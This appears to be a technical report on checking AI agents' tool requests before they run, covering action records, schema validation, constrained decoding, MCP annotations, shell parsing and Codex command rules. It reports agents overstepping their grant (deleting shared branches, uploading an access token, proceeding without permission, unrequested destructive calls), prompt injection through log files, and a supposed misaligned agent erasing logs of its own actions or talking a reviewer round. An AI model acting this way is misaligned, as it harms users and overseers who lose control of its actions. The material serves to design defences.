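# Reading and checking an AI agent's tool requests before they run: action, target and scope

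## What a tool request is and what must be known before it runs

An AI agent is a language model together with software that acts on the model's output by reading and deleting files, querying databases, sending mail, spending money or operating a desktop. The model produces only text. To get something done, it writes a tool request, which other software carries out. The request may be a function call, a shell command (a line of text for an operating system's command interpreter), a script, a database query or a mouse click. Checking a request before it runs means working out what it would do, to which object, and how far the effect would reach, then deciding whether to run it, refer it to a person or refuse it.

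Computer security has a long literature on deciding whether to allow a request. Agents make it harder to work out what a request would do, because the user usually states a goal and the model picks the operations as it goes. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that two routes to the same goal can involve different resources and outside services, and that permission for one route does not necessarily cover the other.

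### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes a contract between application and model. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of each one's inputs. The model decides when to request an operation but never runs anything on its own.

The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model's reply contains either an answer or one or more tool requests. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has an identifier, the tool's name and an input that follows the tool's schema (the developer's statement of which fields exist and what type each has). The application runs the operation and sends the output back with the conversation so far. The model reads the output and replies again, and the loop ends when a reply contains no further request. *Unrolling the Codex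 agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the stretch between a user's message, which may be only one sentence, and the final answer.

A checker should run after the model replies and before the tool executes. Developers can't always arrange this, because some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic tells developers that these tools have normally finished by the time the application receives the reply, so a checker inside the application is too late to stop them.

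### Action, target and scope

*Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating-system security, describes access control in terms of subjects (users, processes) that perform operations on objects (files, network sockets). Two of the terms needed for agents, action and target, come from this description. The **action** is the operation a request would perform, such as read, write, delete, send or pay. The **target** is the object the request would act on, which is different from the name the request uses for it. A file can have several names, any of which may later lead to a different file.

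The list of actions can be short. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that work in a terminal and reduces everything such an agent does to eleven actions, including read, write, create, delete, copy, upload and gaining administrator rights. A rule can then forbid uploads without naming every program that can upload.

The textbook scheme has no separate place for quantity or permanence, which often determine how bad an agent's mistake is. **Scope** covers how many objects the action affects, how much money it involves, which environment it runs in (a test machine or the live service), how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how Anthropic graded harm in sessions of its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a production database scored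 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

An **action record** is the structured statement of action, target and scope that a checker derives from a tool request. How hard it is to derive depends on the form of the request. A *typed call* has a fixed tool name and named arguments with stated types. A *free-form request* contains either text in a language such as shell or Python, or a position on a screen. A typed call can also contain free-form content. For example, the shell tool that Bolin shows has typed fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit, but the command field accepts any shell command. Even when such a call satisfies its schema, the checker may still have to interpret a program.

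### One instruction, four requests

In an invented example, a developer tells an agent on 12 May 2026 to "delete last month's test logs". The agent could answer in any of these ways.

(a) A typed call:

`delete_files(folder="/srv/app/test-logs", from="2026-04-01", to="2026-04-30")`

(b) A shell line:

`find "$LOG_DIR" -name "*.log" -newermt 2026-04-01 ! -newermt 2026-05-01 -delete`

(c) A short Python script:

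```
from pathlib import Path
from settings import LOG_DIR, in_period
for f in Path(LOG_DIR).rglob("*.log"):
    if in_period(f):
        f.unlink()
```

(d) Screen actions in a file manager: click at position (212, 340), hold Shift and click at (212, 655), press the Delete key.

For (a), the tool's name gives the action and the arguments give the target. Suppose that, according to the definition a developer wrote beforehand, the tool runs only on the test server, selects files by the date they were last modified, ignores subfolders and deletes permanently. The number of matching files is still missing, and a lookup has to count them because the call doesn't include it. If there are 212, the finished record is "delete; 212 files in `/srv/app/test-logs` last modified between 1 and 30 April 2026; test server; no undo".

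| Field | (a) typed call | (b) shell line | (c) script | (d) clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | In the tool's name | In the last option of a search command | In a method call inside a loop | Depends on which window is active |
| Target | In the arguments | Folder hidden behind a variable | Folder and period both hidden in another file | Absent: positions only |
| Number of objects | Needs a lookup | Needs a lookup, subfolders included | Needs a lookup, after someone has read the other file | Needs a view of the screen |
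| Environment | In the tool's definition | Wherever the shell happens to run | Wherever Python happens to run | Whichever machine the window shows |
| Undo | In the tool's definition | Known only to someone who knows `find` | Known only to someone who knows `unlink` | Depends on the file manager's settings |

A programmer would guess right about (b) and probably about (c), but could not be sure, because `LOG_DIR` could hold any path and importing the `settings` file could run other code before the loop begins. In (d), the same three gestures would delete a month of logs or a month of invoices, depending on what was on the screen.

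Sistla and colleagues point out that the file and network operations of a script or shell command are hard to predict from its text, but that running it to find out may change the machine or send data away before the monitor can stop it. They therefore run each command in a disposable environment first. A typed call does not need this trial run, provided that the tool does what its definition states.

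### Four separate questions

Calling a request "valid" or "allowed" can mean that it is well formed, that its effect is known, that the rules permit it, or that the user authorised it. The log example shows how these meanings differ.

A call is well formed when the tool exists and each argument has the right type. Developers do skip this check, and AWS's guidance *Secure agent tool usage* lists a common fault in which teams validate the parameters that users supply but not those that the model generates. But a well-formed call can still be badly wrong. If the model wrote 2016 for 2026 in the `from` field, the call would pass the check and delete ten years of logs.

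Correct dates are also not enough to establish what the call would do. `/srv/app/test-logs` might be a link to an archive that the audit team shares, in which case the archive would lose its files. The same command can also have different effects at different times. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and then leaks the inventory by issuing the identical upload command again.

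Even if the checker correctly determines that a request would delete 212 log files from April on the test server, it may still have to refuse. A company rule may require everyone to keep logs for ninety days, whatever the user asked for. Checking a request against the rules is only reliable if the rules are sound and complete. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy.

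Finally, drop the ninety-day rule and let the policy allow the agent to delete anything in the folder. A call that covers March as well as April is well formed, its effect is plain and the policy permits it, but the user asked for April. (The user's words leave room for dispute too. "Last month" could mean the past thirty days, and "test logs" could mean the output of automated tests or everything the test server writes.)

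Zhou and Zhang's terms are useful for this last step. A *permission* is a policy entry that allows a specific operation. A *grant* is the part of their authority that a user hands over for one task, and an *approval* is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. The availability of a tool to the agent does not establish any of these. Completing the task doesn't either, because the agent may have exceeded its grant along the way.

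Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the automatic reviewer in its coding agent, describes two cases that show how easily permission can be mistaken for authorisation. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern it had written, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic's reviewer, itself a language model, has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and it is not enough for the action to be related to the user's goal. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the reviewer had let through, it found that in most cases the reviewer had correctly recognised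 the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action.

### Why an agent may request something harmful

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might request a harmful action. The first is overeager help, where the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by deleting March's logs because the disk is still nearly full. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, as when the agent takes a folder for test data but the live service writes there too. The third is prompt injection, where text planted in a file, web page or tool output redirects the agent towards an attacker's purpose. Log files can easily carry such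 text because they often record what strangers have sent to a server. The fourth is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal and might, for example, delete the logs because they record its earlier actions. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this fourth kind in practice, and that it had tuned its reviewer to overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had examples.

All four can produce identical requests, so a checker can seldom tell the cause from the request. It can still block the request without knowing the cause.

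The check sits outside the model because an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "delete only what the user named", depends on the same judgement that went wrong in each of the four cases. AWS warns against tool limits that only the agent's own reasoning enforces, since an injected prompt could then invoke tools beyond the agent's intended scope with nothing outside the model to stop it. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the session record before its reviewer reads it, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier".

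Better training reduces the number of bad requests, but not reliably from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in this respect. In the same interview, carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, she described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness" when a task runs into difficulty.

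### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

Operating system designers faced a version of this problem too, since they had to run programs they could not trust. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a **reference monitor**, a component that checks every access to every protected object, that no program can bypass or alter, and that is small enough for people to verify.

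A tool request has to be checked before it runs. An alarm that watches the log folder would report the deletion of the April files only after they were gone. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts each request to the operating system's kernel before the kernel executes it, so a refused operation never takes effect.

Checking "every access" is the hard part. Zhou and Zhang note that one agent action can set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. *Kairos* (2026), another monitor design, objects that checks made when the agent submits its tool calls cover only the actions the agent declares. A Python script is one declared action, whatever it goes on to do. Checks may also cover only a product's own tools. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex (operating-system limits that hold whatever the command text contains) applies to the built-in shell tool, and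 Bolin writes that tools from other suppliers must provide their own guardrails. So a checker that guards only the shell tool is not a reference monitor for the whole agent.

In *Agenra*, the agent can call tools but cannot change the policy or issue approvals. Sistla and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the whole policy and can make the agent issue any command. Their guarantees depend on the monitor being out of that adversary's reach.

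Even a perfectly placed monitor can lack the facts for a firm answer. Whether an effect is authorised often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can fully specify in advance. *Kairos* concludes that a monitor limited to yes or no must err towards either refusing legitimate work or allowing attacks. This is a good reason to allow a third answer, "ask".

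The other old idea comes from Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code) was installed in a system directory, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had its own permission to write in that directory, which also contained the company's billing file. When a user gave the billing file's name, the compiler passed it to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

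The access check had worked as designed. The compiler was a **confused deputy**, a program that misuses authority it holds for one party because another party has told it what to act on. Lecture notes from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, trace the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the system. GNU's dictionary entry *confused deputy* attributes it to the separation of designation from authorisation, meaning that one party names the object and another party's right permits the access.

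An agent is a deputy of this kind, but many more people can influence it. It acts with the user's credentials, and anyone whose text reaches the model can name a target. If a line in a log file leads the agent to delete a different folder, an attacker has chosen the folder, and the operating system allows the deletion because the user's account has the right to make it. The "cancel my job" case has the same structure, except that the agent guessed the name and there was no attacker. A checker therefore needs to know the *provenance* of each value in the request, meaning whether it came from the user, a trusted lookup, untrusted content or the model's guess. Tracing provenance can require showing the checker untrusted text. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its reviewer because attackers can plant text in them, and it accepts that the reviewer then cannot tell whether the agent found a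 job's identifier in a query result or made it up.

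## Designing tools whose calls can be read

The easiest way to get a reliable action record is to have the model fill one in when it calls a tool. If a tool does only one kind of thing, and its arguments give the target and scope, the checker can copy most of the record from the call. The developer interprets the action once, when writing the tool, so the checker doesn't have to work out what each command means.

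### One broad tool or several narrow ones

Suppose a developer wants an agent to handle a shop's orders. The developer could write a single tool, `run_sql(query)`, which accepts any query in the database language SQL, or a set of narrow tools such as `get_order(order_id)`, `list_orders(customer_id, month)` and `refund_order(order_id, amount)`. The single tool is quick to write and can do anything the agent's database account can do, but its only argument is a program, so a checker can learn almost nothing from the call's fields without interpreting the SQL. In `refund_order(order_id="8841", amount=30)`, the checker can see the action, the target and the amount, and if the developer wrote the tool correctly, no arguments can make it delete data.

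Chio, a Rust library of checks for agents, has a function that turns a tool's name and arguments into a category of action. From a `read_file` call it gets "file read" and the path. From `bash` it gets "shell command" and the command line as one string, and from `run_sql` it gets "database query" and the query text. For the last two, another component still has to parse the string to determine what the call would do.

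Chio's function uses lists of common tool names and looks for a path in fields such as `path` or `filename`. The log example's `delete_files` isn't on any of the lists, so the function would return the call as a generic tool invocation, not marked as a deletion. The tool's developer knows what it does and can register a mapping alongside it: the action is delete, `folder` holds the target, and `from` and `to` limit the scope. The tool needs no argument for the environment because it runs only on the test server.

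Narrow tools make an agent less flexible. An agent with `run_sql` can answer an unforeseen question, such as which customers ordered twice in one day, while an agent with the three narrow tools may have to give up. It may also call the wrong tool. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested thirteen models on simulated services that included a file system and a trading account. One set of 200 conversations left out a function that the task needed, and some models instead called one that deleted something, sent something or made a payment. In that set, xLAM-2-3B, a small open model, made 129 destructive calls that the task did not require.

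Typed calls can also be slower and less accurate than code. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks, comparing typed calls written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with Python scripts the models wrote to call the same functions. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. On a smaller set of tasks where each call needed the result of the previous one, most models also finished sooner with a script, often in about half the time.

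When issuing many typed calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 produced complete batches of 70 but none of 100. An agent that deleted 212 logs with one call per file could hit the same limit, so it makes sense to let `delete_files` take a folder and a date range. A narrow tool should do only one kind of thing, but it can act on many objects in one call.

The scripts in that experiment called typed functions, so a developer can put a checker inside those functions to examine each call as the script makes it. This works only if the script cannot reach files or the network any other way. Even then, the checker can examine a later call only after the earlier ones have taken effect.

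The remaining drawback is maintenance. Every tool needs a definition, tests and someone to update it when the service changes. A long list of tools could also confuse the model, although the evidence for this is weak. When Patel and colleagues padded the list to 128 tool definitions, accuracy on typed calls fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, in a sample of only 31 tasks. The added tools came from unrelated subject areas. A developer who splits one database tool into forty gets forty similar tools, which are probably harder for the model to tell apart.

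A reasonable compromise is to write narrow tools for the most frequent requests and for actions that can do damage, such as deleting, sending and paying. A broad tool that runs under a read-only account can then be kept for exploration.

### Validating a typed call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which servers offer tools to agents. Each tool has an input schema in JSON Schema, a notation for stating what a JSON object may contain. For the log example, a developer could write:

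```
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "description": "Permanently delete files last modified between two dates, inclusive. Test server only. Ignores subfolders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["/srv/app/test-logs", "/srv/app/build-logs"]
      },
      "from": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "to":   {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
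    },
    "required": ["folder", "from", "to"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Validation then takes six steps, and a failure at any of them stops the call.

1. Parse the JSON. Text that contains the same field twice needs care, because one parser may keep the first value and another the last. The safe course is to refuse it, and to pass the tool the parsed object instead of the original text.
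2. Look up the tool's name in the list of tools that this agent may use. Models do invent tools. Kovalenko and Redchych found 464 calls to functions that did not exist in the logs of 4,388 conversations.
3. Check that each value has the right type, so that a date is a string and an amount is a number.
4. Check each value against its permitted list, range, length or pattern. The `enum` line restricts `folder` to two values. In the current edition of JSON Schema, `format` is only a comment by default, so the developer has to switch on date checking in the validator.
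5. Refuse the call if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present. The line `"additionalProperties": false` brings about the second refusal.
6. Apply the rules that involve more than one field. JSON Schema has no standard way to require that `to` is not earlier than `from`, so the developer writes this rule in ordinary code.

Here are three bad calls:

```
delete_files(folder="/srv/app", from="2026-04-01", to="2026-04-30")

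delete_files(folder="/srv/app/test-logs", from="2026-04-01",
             to="2026-04-30", name="debug*")

delete_files(folder="/srv/app/build-logs", from="2026-04-01", to="2026-04-30")
```

The first call fails at step 4 because `/srv/app` is not on the list. The second fails at step 5 because `name` is an unknown field. The model evidently meant to delete only the debug logs, and a tool that ignored `name` would have deleted all of April's logs. The third call passes every step, even though the user was talking about the test logs. Nothing in the call shows this, and the agent may legitimately clean the build logs on another day.

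Dates can go wrong in the same way. A rule at step 6 that allows at most 31 days would stop the call with 2016 instead of 2026, but not a request for all of March. The developer could also replace both dates with a single `month` field. The model then could not request a ten-year range, but the user could no longer ask the agent to delete a single week.

AWS's developer guide *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* spreads these checks over several layers. The schema check runs just before the tool's code. Business rules, such as a maximum payment, are applied at a gateway in front of the tools, where staff can audit and change them without redeploying anything. AWS also advises developers to return errors that identify the kind of failure without exposing internal details. It recommends an alarm on the failure rate, since a jump may come from an injection attempt or a misconfigured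 tool.

### Constrained decoding

The layer that AWS describes as the cheapest is **constrained decoding**, which works while the model generates its output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. In constrained decoding, that software tracks how far the output has advanced through the schema, removes every token that could not continue a valid object, and picks from the rest. Once the model has written `"folder": "/srv/app/`, the only tokens left are those that lead to `test-logs` or `build-logs`. The model cannot write a `name` field, because the schema has none.

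Developers usually turn this on with the `strict` setting in the tool's definition. AWS recommends combining it with fixed lists of allowed values and a ban on extra fields. AWS also recommends that the application still check relationships between fields, conditions that depend on the state of other systems, and values the model can't know. A reply that reaches its length limit can also be cut off in the middle of an object.

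Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but can make a wrong call harder to notice. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the payment logs. Without the constraint, the model might write `/srv/app/payment-logs`, and step 4 would stop the call. With the constraint, a model that has started the call must choose one of the two listed folders, so the wrong call passes validation. The closed list is still useful because it limits the mistake to two folders the developer considered safe for the tool. The developer can reduce the risk further by adding a value such as `not_listed`, which makes the tool return an error and gives the model a valid way to abandon the call.

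### How often models get the call right

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of typed calls. For single requests, a program parses the model's call into a syntax tree (its parts and how they nest) and compares it with a reference answer, so no language model has to judge it. The offline part of BFCL version 4 has 4,441 prompts, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Some prompts offer only functions that do not fit the request, and the correct answer is to call none.

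Patel and colleagues used a sample of 309 tasks from version 4. A model got credit for a task only if it made every required call with the right arguments. Scores on typed calls ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a margin of four or five points either way. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 84.5%. When models had to pick one of several functions, their accuracy, averaged over all 14 models, was 95.4% on curated requests but 73.1% on requests from real users.

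These figures are a rough guide to how often a call would do the wrong thing. GPT-4o, a model from November 2024, scored 81.9%, almost ten points above GPT-5.6-Sol. The older model is unlikely to be more capable, so some of the misses are probably disagreements with the reference answers, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge may contain errors. The scoring is also too lenient to check targets reliably. It removes punctuation and capitalization before comparing values, so `/srv/app/test-logs` and `/srv/apptest/logs` would count as the same answer even though they are different folders. The functions in the test only returned their arguments, so no model had to deal with a real service.

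For longer conversations, BFCL runs the calls in simulated services. After each user message, it compares the state of those services with the state that the reference calls produce, and it checks that the results of the reference calls appear among the model's. Kovalenko and Redchych tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on this part. It completed 71.5% of the basic conversations and averaged 64.9% across the basic and harder versions. The harder versions have missing functions, missing information or very long inputs. They could not afford to test the larger Claude Opus 5.5.

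BFCL does not penalize an extra call if the final state is correct. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore rescored the same runs and failed any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a repeated write.

| Model, 200 basic conversations | BFCL score | Unrequested destructive calls | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B (small, open) | 77.0% | 48 | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 17 | 69.0% |

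The stricter score reverses the ranking of the two models and is more useful for deciding how much checking an agent needs. Schema validation does little to catch these extra calls, because they can be well formed.

### Existing vocabularies for the record

A developer does not have to invent the fields of an action record. The most detailed existing vocabulary comes from OAuth, the standard by which a user lets an application act on an account with limited rights. Ordinary OAuth expresses those rights as short strings called scopes, a narrower use of the word than in this report. A scope can express "read the profile" but is too coarse for "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, therefore added structured objects with these fields:

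- `type`, the only required field, determines what else the object may contain.
- `locations` gives the servers or resources concerned.
- `actions` lists the operations, such as read or cancel.
- `datatypes` lists the kinds of data, such as contacts or photos.
- `identifier` names one specific resource.
- `privileges` gives a level of access, such as admin.

Each type can add fields of its own, as a payment type does for the amount and the creditor. A request for the log deletion might look like this, with an invented type and two invented date fields:

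```
{
  "type": "log_deletion",
  "locations": ["https://test.example.com"],
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "identifier": "/srv/app/test-logs",
  "modified_from": "2026-04-01",
  "modified_to": "2026-04-30"
}
```

A server that receives such an object must refuse it if the type is unknown or if any field is unknown, missing, of the wrong type or invalid (steps 3 to 5 above). Lists within an object apply in every combination, so an object with the actions read and write and the data types contacts and photos requests all four combinations. If a developer put "read the archive" and "delete the test logs" into one object, the grant would include deleting the archive, so these requests need two separate objects.

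The vocabulary describes the permissions an application requests, so a checker can compare a later call with what the user granted. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general method for this comparison because the meaning of the values depends on the service. For example, `write` may include reading in one service but not in another. The standard also has no machine-readable descriptions of the types. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for applications to look them up.

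Cedar, a policy language from AWS, has a smaller vocabulary for describing each request. The **principal** is whoever makes the request, the **action** is the operation, the **resource** is the object, and the **context** holds any other facts that policies may use, such as the time. In the log example, the principal would be the agent working for the developer, the action would be `delete_files`, and the resource would be the folder. AWS's gateway for agents makes the tool's arguments available to policies as `context.input`. A rule on `context.input.folder` compares text, which may not match the folder's real location.

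Including the principal in the action record is useful because the same deletion might be acceptable from a developer's agent but not from one that answers customers' emails, even though the call's arguments are identical.

### Tool annotations and who supplies them

MCP's annotations are a third vocabulary, which describes the tool rather than the individual call. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains the four that bear on risk. Each is true or false, and has a cautious default if the tool's author omits it.

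| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | `delete_files` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | True | True |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeat of the same call has no further effect | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or systems | True | False |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only when the tool is not read-only. An idempotent call can still be destructive. Software can retry `delete_files` after a network failure because a second identical call normally has nothing left to delete, but the first call permanently removes the files.

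An application can use the annotations to decide when to ask the user. It might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. This works only if the annotations are true, and whoever runs the server writes them. That may be a stranger, the application can't see the server's code run, and nothing in the protocol ensures that the annotations match what the code does. A malicious operator can label a tool read-only and have it delete files when the agent calls it. An honest developer can also get a label wrong, for instance by adding a write operation to the tool and forgetting to change the label.

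The designers of MCP disagreed about whether tool annotations had any value. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a flag that it could not trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They settled on calling every annotation a hint, and the standard requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If an application treats a tool as destructive because an untrusted server labels it that way, the worst result is an unnecessary question, but the application should not skip a confirmation because such a server labels a tool harmless. According to the Model Context Protocol project, most applications trust any server that the user has chosen to install.

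A developer with a test copy of the service can check the annotations. Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of BFCL's 128 functions in its simulator, compared the state before and after, and found that 79 only read and 49 wrote. This procedure can show that a function changes something, but not whether the change counts as destructive. For that they asked two people and two language models, whose answers differed on 11 of the 49. Both people labelled overwriting a file's contents as not destructive, while both models labelled it as destructive. Depending on the definition, Claude Haiku 5.5 made either 70 or 201 unrequested destructive calls, so an organisation that relies on `destructiveHint` should write down its definition of "destructive".

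The annotations also have to reach software that acts on them. When Kovalenko and Redchych added accurate annotations to the function descriptions that models read, none of the eight models they tested changed measurably in accuracy. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five.

An annotation covers every call to a tool, so it is most informative when the tool is narrow. For a `run_shell` tool, the only accurate annotations are the cautious defaults: a call may write data, destroy data, have further effects if repeated, and contact outside systems. These annotations are the same whether the command lists a folder or erases a disk, so the checker has to read the command itself.

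## Reading shell commands

Even a short shell line is a program. The shell language has variables, loops, conditions and functions, and one line can start several programs, feed the output of one into another and write the result to a file. A checker sees only the text, but the shell determines much of what the line does as it runs.

### What the shell fills in at run time

Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, give a precise definition of the shell language in POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems that most shells roughly follow. The language is unusual because the shell *expands* the words of a command before running it, which means that it replaces parts of the text with other text. Expansion has four stages:

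1. The shell replaces `~` with the path of the home folder, variables with their values, arithmetic with its result, and each command substitution, written `$(...)`, with the output of the command inside it.
2. It splits the resulting text into separate words, except inside quotation marks.
3. It replaces wildcard patterns such as `*.log` with the names of matching files, again except inside quotation marks.
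4. It removes the quotation marks.

Here is variant (b) of the log example again:

`find "$LOG_DIR" -name "*.log" -newermt 2026-04-01 ! -newermt 2026-05-01 -delete`

A checker cannot finish the first stage, because the value of `LOG_DIR` isn't in the text. If the variable is empty, the line as written fails with an error. Without the quotation marks around `$LOG_DIR`, the shell would drop the empty value, and the usual Linux version of `find` would start deleting from the current folder. The marks around `*.log` pass the pattern to `find` unchanged. Without them, the shell would first look for matches in the current folder, and if it found only `app.log`, the command would delete only files with that name.

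Command substitution is even harder to check. In `rm $(cat list.txt)`, the names of the files to delete are in `list.txt`. Running the inner command to read them would be harmless here, but not in general. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script from the games service Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its programmers had misunderstood expansion.

### The limits of parsing without running

*Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen) describes a static parser for the POSIX shell, which finds a script's structure without running any of it, and explains why the parser was hard to write. The shell was designed to read a piece of a script, run it, and then read the next piece, so where one word ends and the next begins can depend on what has already run. The official grammar is also ambiguous.

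Regis-Gianas, in *Parsing Posix [S]hell*, makes the stronger claim that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can parse every shell script correctly without running it. The argument uses the `alias` command, which lets a script give a new name to a piece of text, including a keyword such as `for`. Suppose a script defines `mystery` as an alias for `for` only if some other program succeeds. A later line that begins with `mystery` is then either a valid loop or a syntax error, depending on whether that program succeeds. To parse all such scripts, a parser would have to predict the outcome of any program, which is known to be impossible.

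This result covers every possible script and implies little about ordinary ones. Bash, the most common shell on Linux, ignores aliases by default when no one is typing commands into it. Static parsing is also useful in practice. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, by Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, used it to analyse scripts that install and remove software on Debian, a version of Linux.

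Expansion is the larger obstacle for a checker, because a perfect syntax tree of variant (b) still contains `$LOG_DIR`. Greenberg and Blatt define what a command does once the variables, files and running processes are known. Their tool steps through a script with simulated system calls, but neither the definition nor the tool supplies the missing values. The standard also leaves some behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined", and found differences among the seven shells they tested. A checker should therefore parse a line by the rules of the shell that will run it.

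Tools that try to determine what a script does, not just how it is structured, have weaker guarantees. *ShellFuzzer* (2024), a paper on testing shells, describes an analyser for Bash that found real bugs in open-source scripts. Because Bash is dynamic, the analyser may miss problems or report ones that aren't real.

### From a line to an action record

A checker can still extract a good deal from an ordinary line, as long as it marks what it can't determine as unknown. Take a line in which the folder is written out:

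`cd /srv/app && timeout 60 find test-logs -name "*.log" -delete 2> errors.txt`

1. Tokenise the line, which means dividing it into words and operators. Splitting at spaces is not enough, since `"old logs"` in quotation marks is one word and `a&&b` contains two words and an operator.
2. Build the syntax tree. Here the top of the tree is `&&`, with one command on each side. In other lines, the tree also shows commands inside loops and substitutions.
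3. Split the tree into individual commands, and keep their order and the operators between them. The `cd` command changes the folder in which `find` will look for `test-logs`. With `&&`, the second command runs only if the first succeeds. With a semicolon it would run anyway, and if `/srv/app` did not exist, it would search for `test-logs` in whatever folder the shell was in before.
4. Strip wrappers, which are programs that run another command. `timeout 60` stops a command after 60 seconds, so the command of interest starts at `find`. The checker has to know that `timeout` takes the 60 for itself, or it would mistake the number for the name of a program.
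5. Identify the program and any subcommand. `find` has no subcommands, but `git log` shows a project's history and `git push` sends code to a server. The subcommand isn't always the second word, because git accepts options before it.
6. Separate options from operands. Operands are the things a program works on, here `test-logs`, and options change what the program does to them. `*.log` belongs to the option `-name`, and `-delete` turns a search into a deletion.
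7. Read redirections as file access. `2>` sends error messages to `errors.txt`. The shell opens this file itself and empties it before `find` starts, so the record needs a write to `errors.txt`, although no program in the line received that name as an argument.

The resulting record has two entries: delete everything whose name ends in `.log` in `/srv/app/test-logs` and its subfolders, and overwrite `/srv/app/errors.txt`. The checker still has to find out whether either path is a link and how many files match.

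Step 6 takes the most work, because every program defines its own options. POSIX documents 160 utilities, but it doesn't cover git, Docker or most other tools that coding agents use. A checker needs a separate table for each program it can interpret, and has to treat the rest as unknown. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a much simpler parser, which splits a command line into segments and returns the program names for a permission check. Those names show that a line runs `find`, but not whether `find` will list files or delete them.

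### The command rules in Codex

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that let users write rules about shell commands. They differ in how much of the shell language they try to interpret.

A Codex rule describes how a command begins. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules* documentation, the pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches any command that starts with these three words, such as `gh pr view 7888`. It doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, where an option comes in between. Each rule allows a command, prompts the user or forbids it, and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. An allowed command runs outside the sandbox without asking the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company uses such rules itself so that Codex doesn't treat every shell command as equally safe.

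Agents often pass a whole script to the shell as one string, using `bash -lc`. Codex splits the script and checks each command separately only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. In OpenAI's example, `git add . && rm -rf /`, a rule that allows `git add` does not allow `rm -rf /`. If the script contains a redirection, a substitution, a variable, a wildcard or control flow such as a loop, Codex compares its rules with the whole invocation, which consists of `bash`, `-lc` and the script as a single argument.

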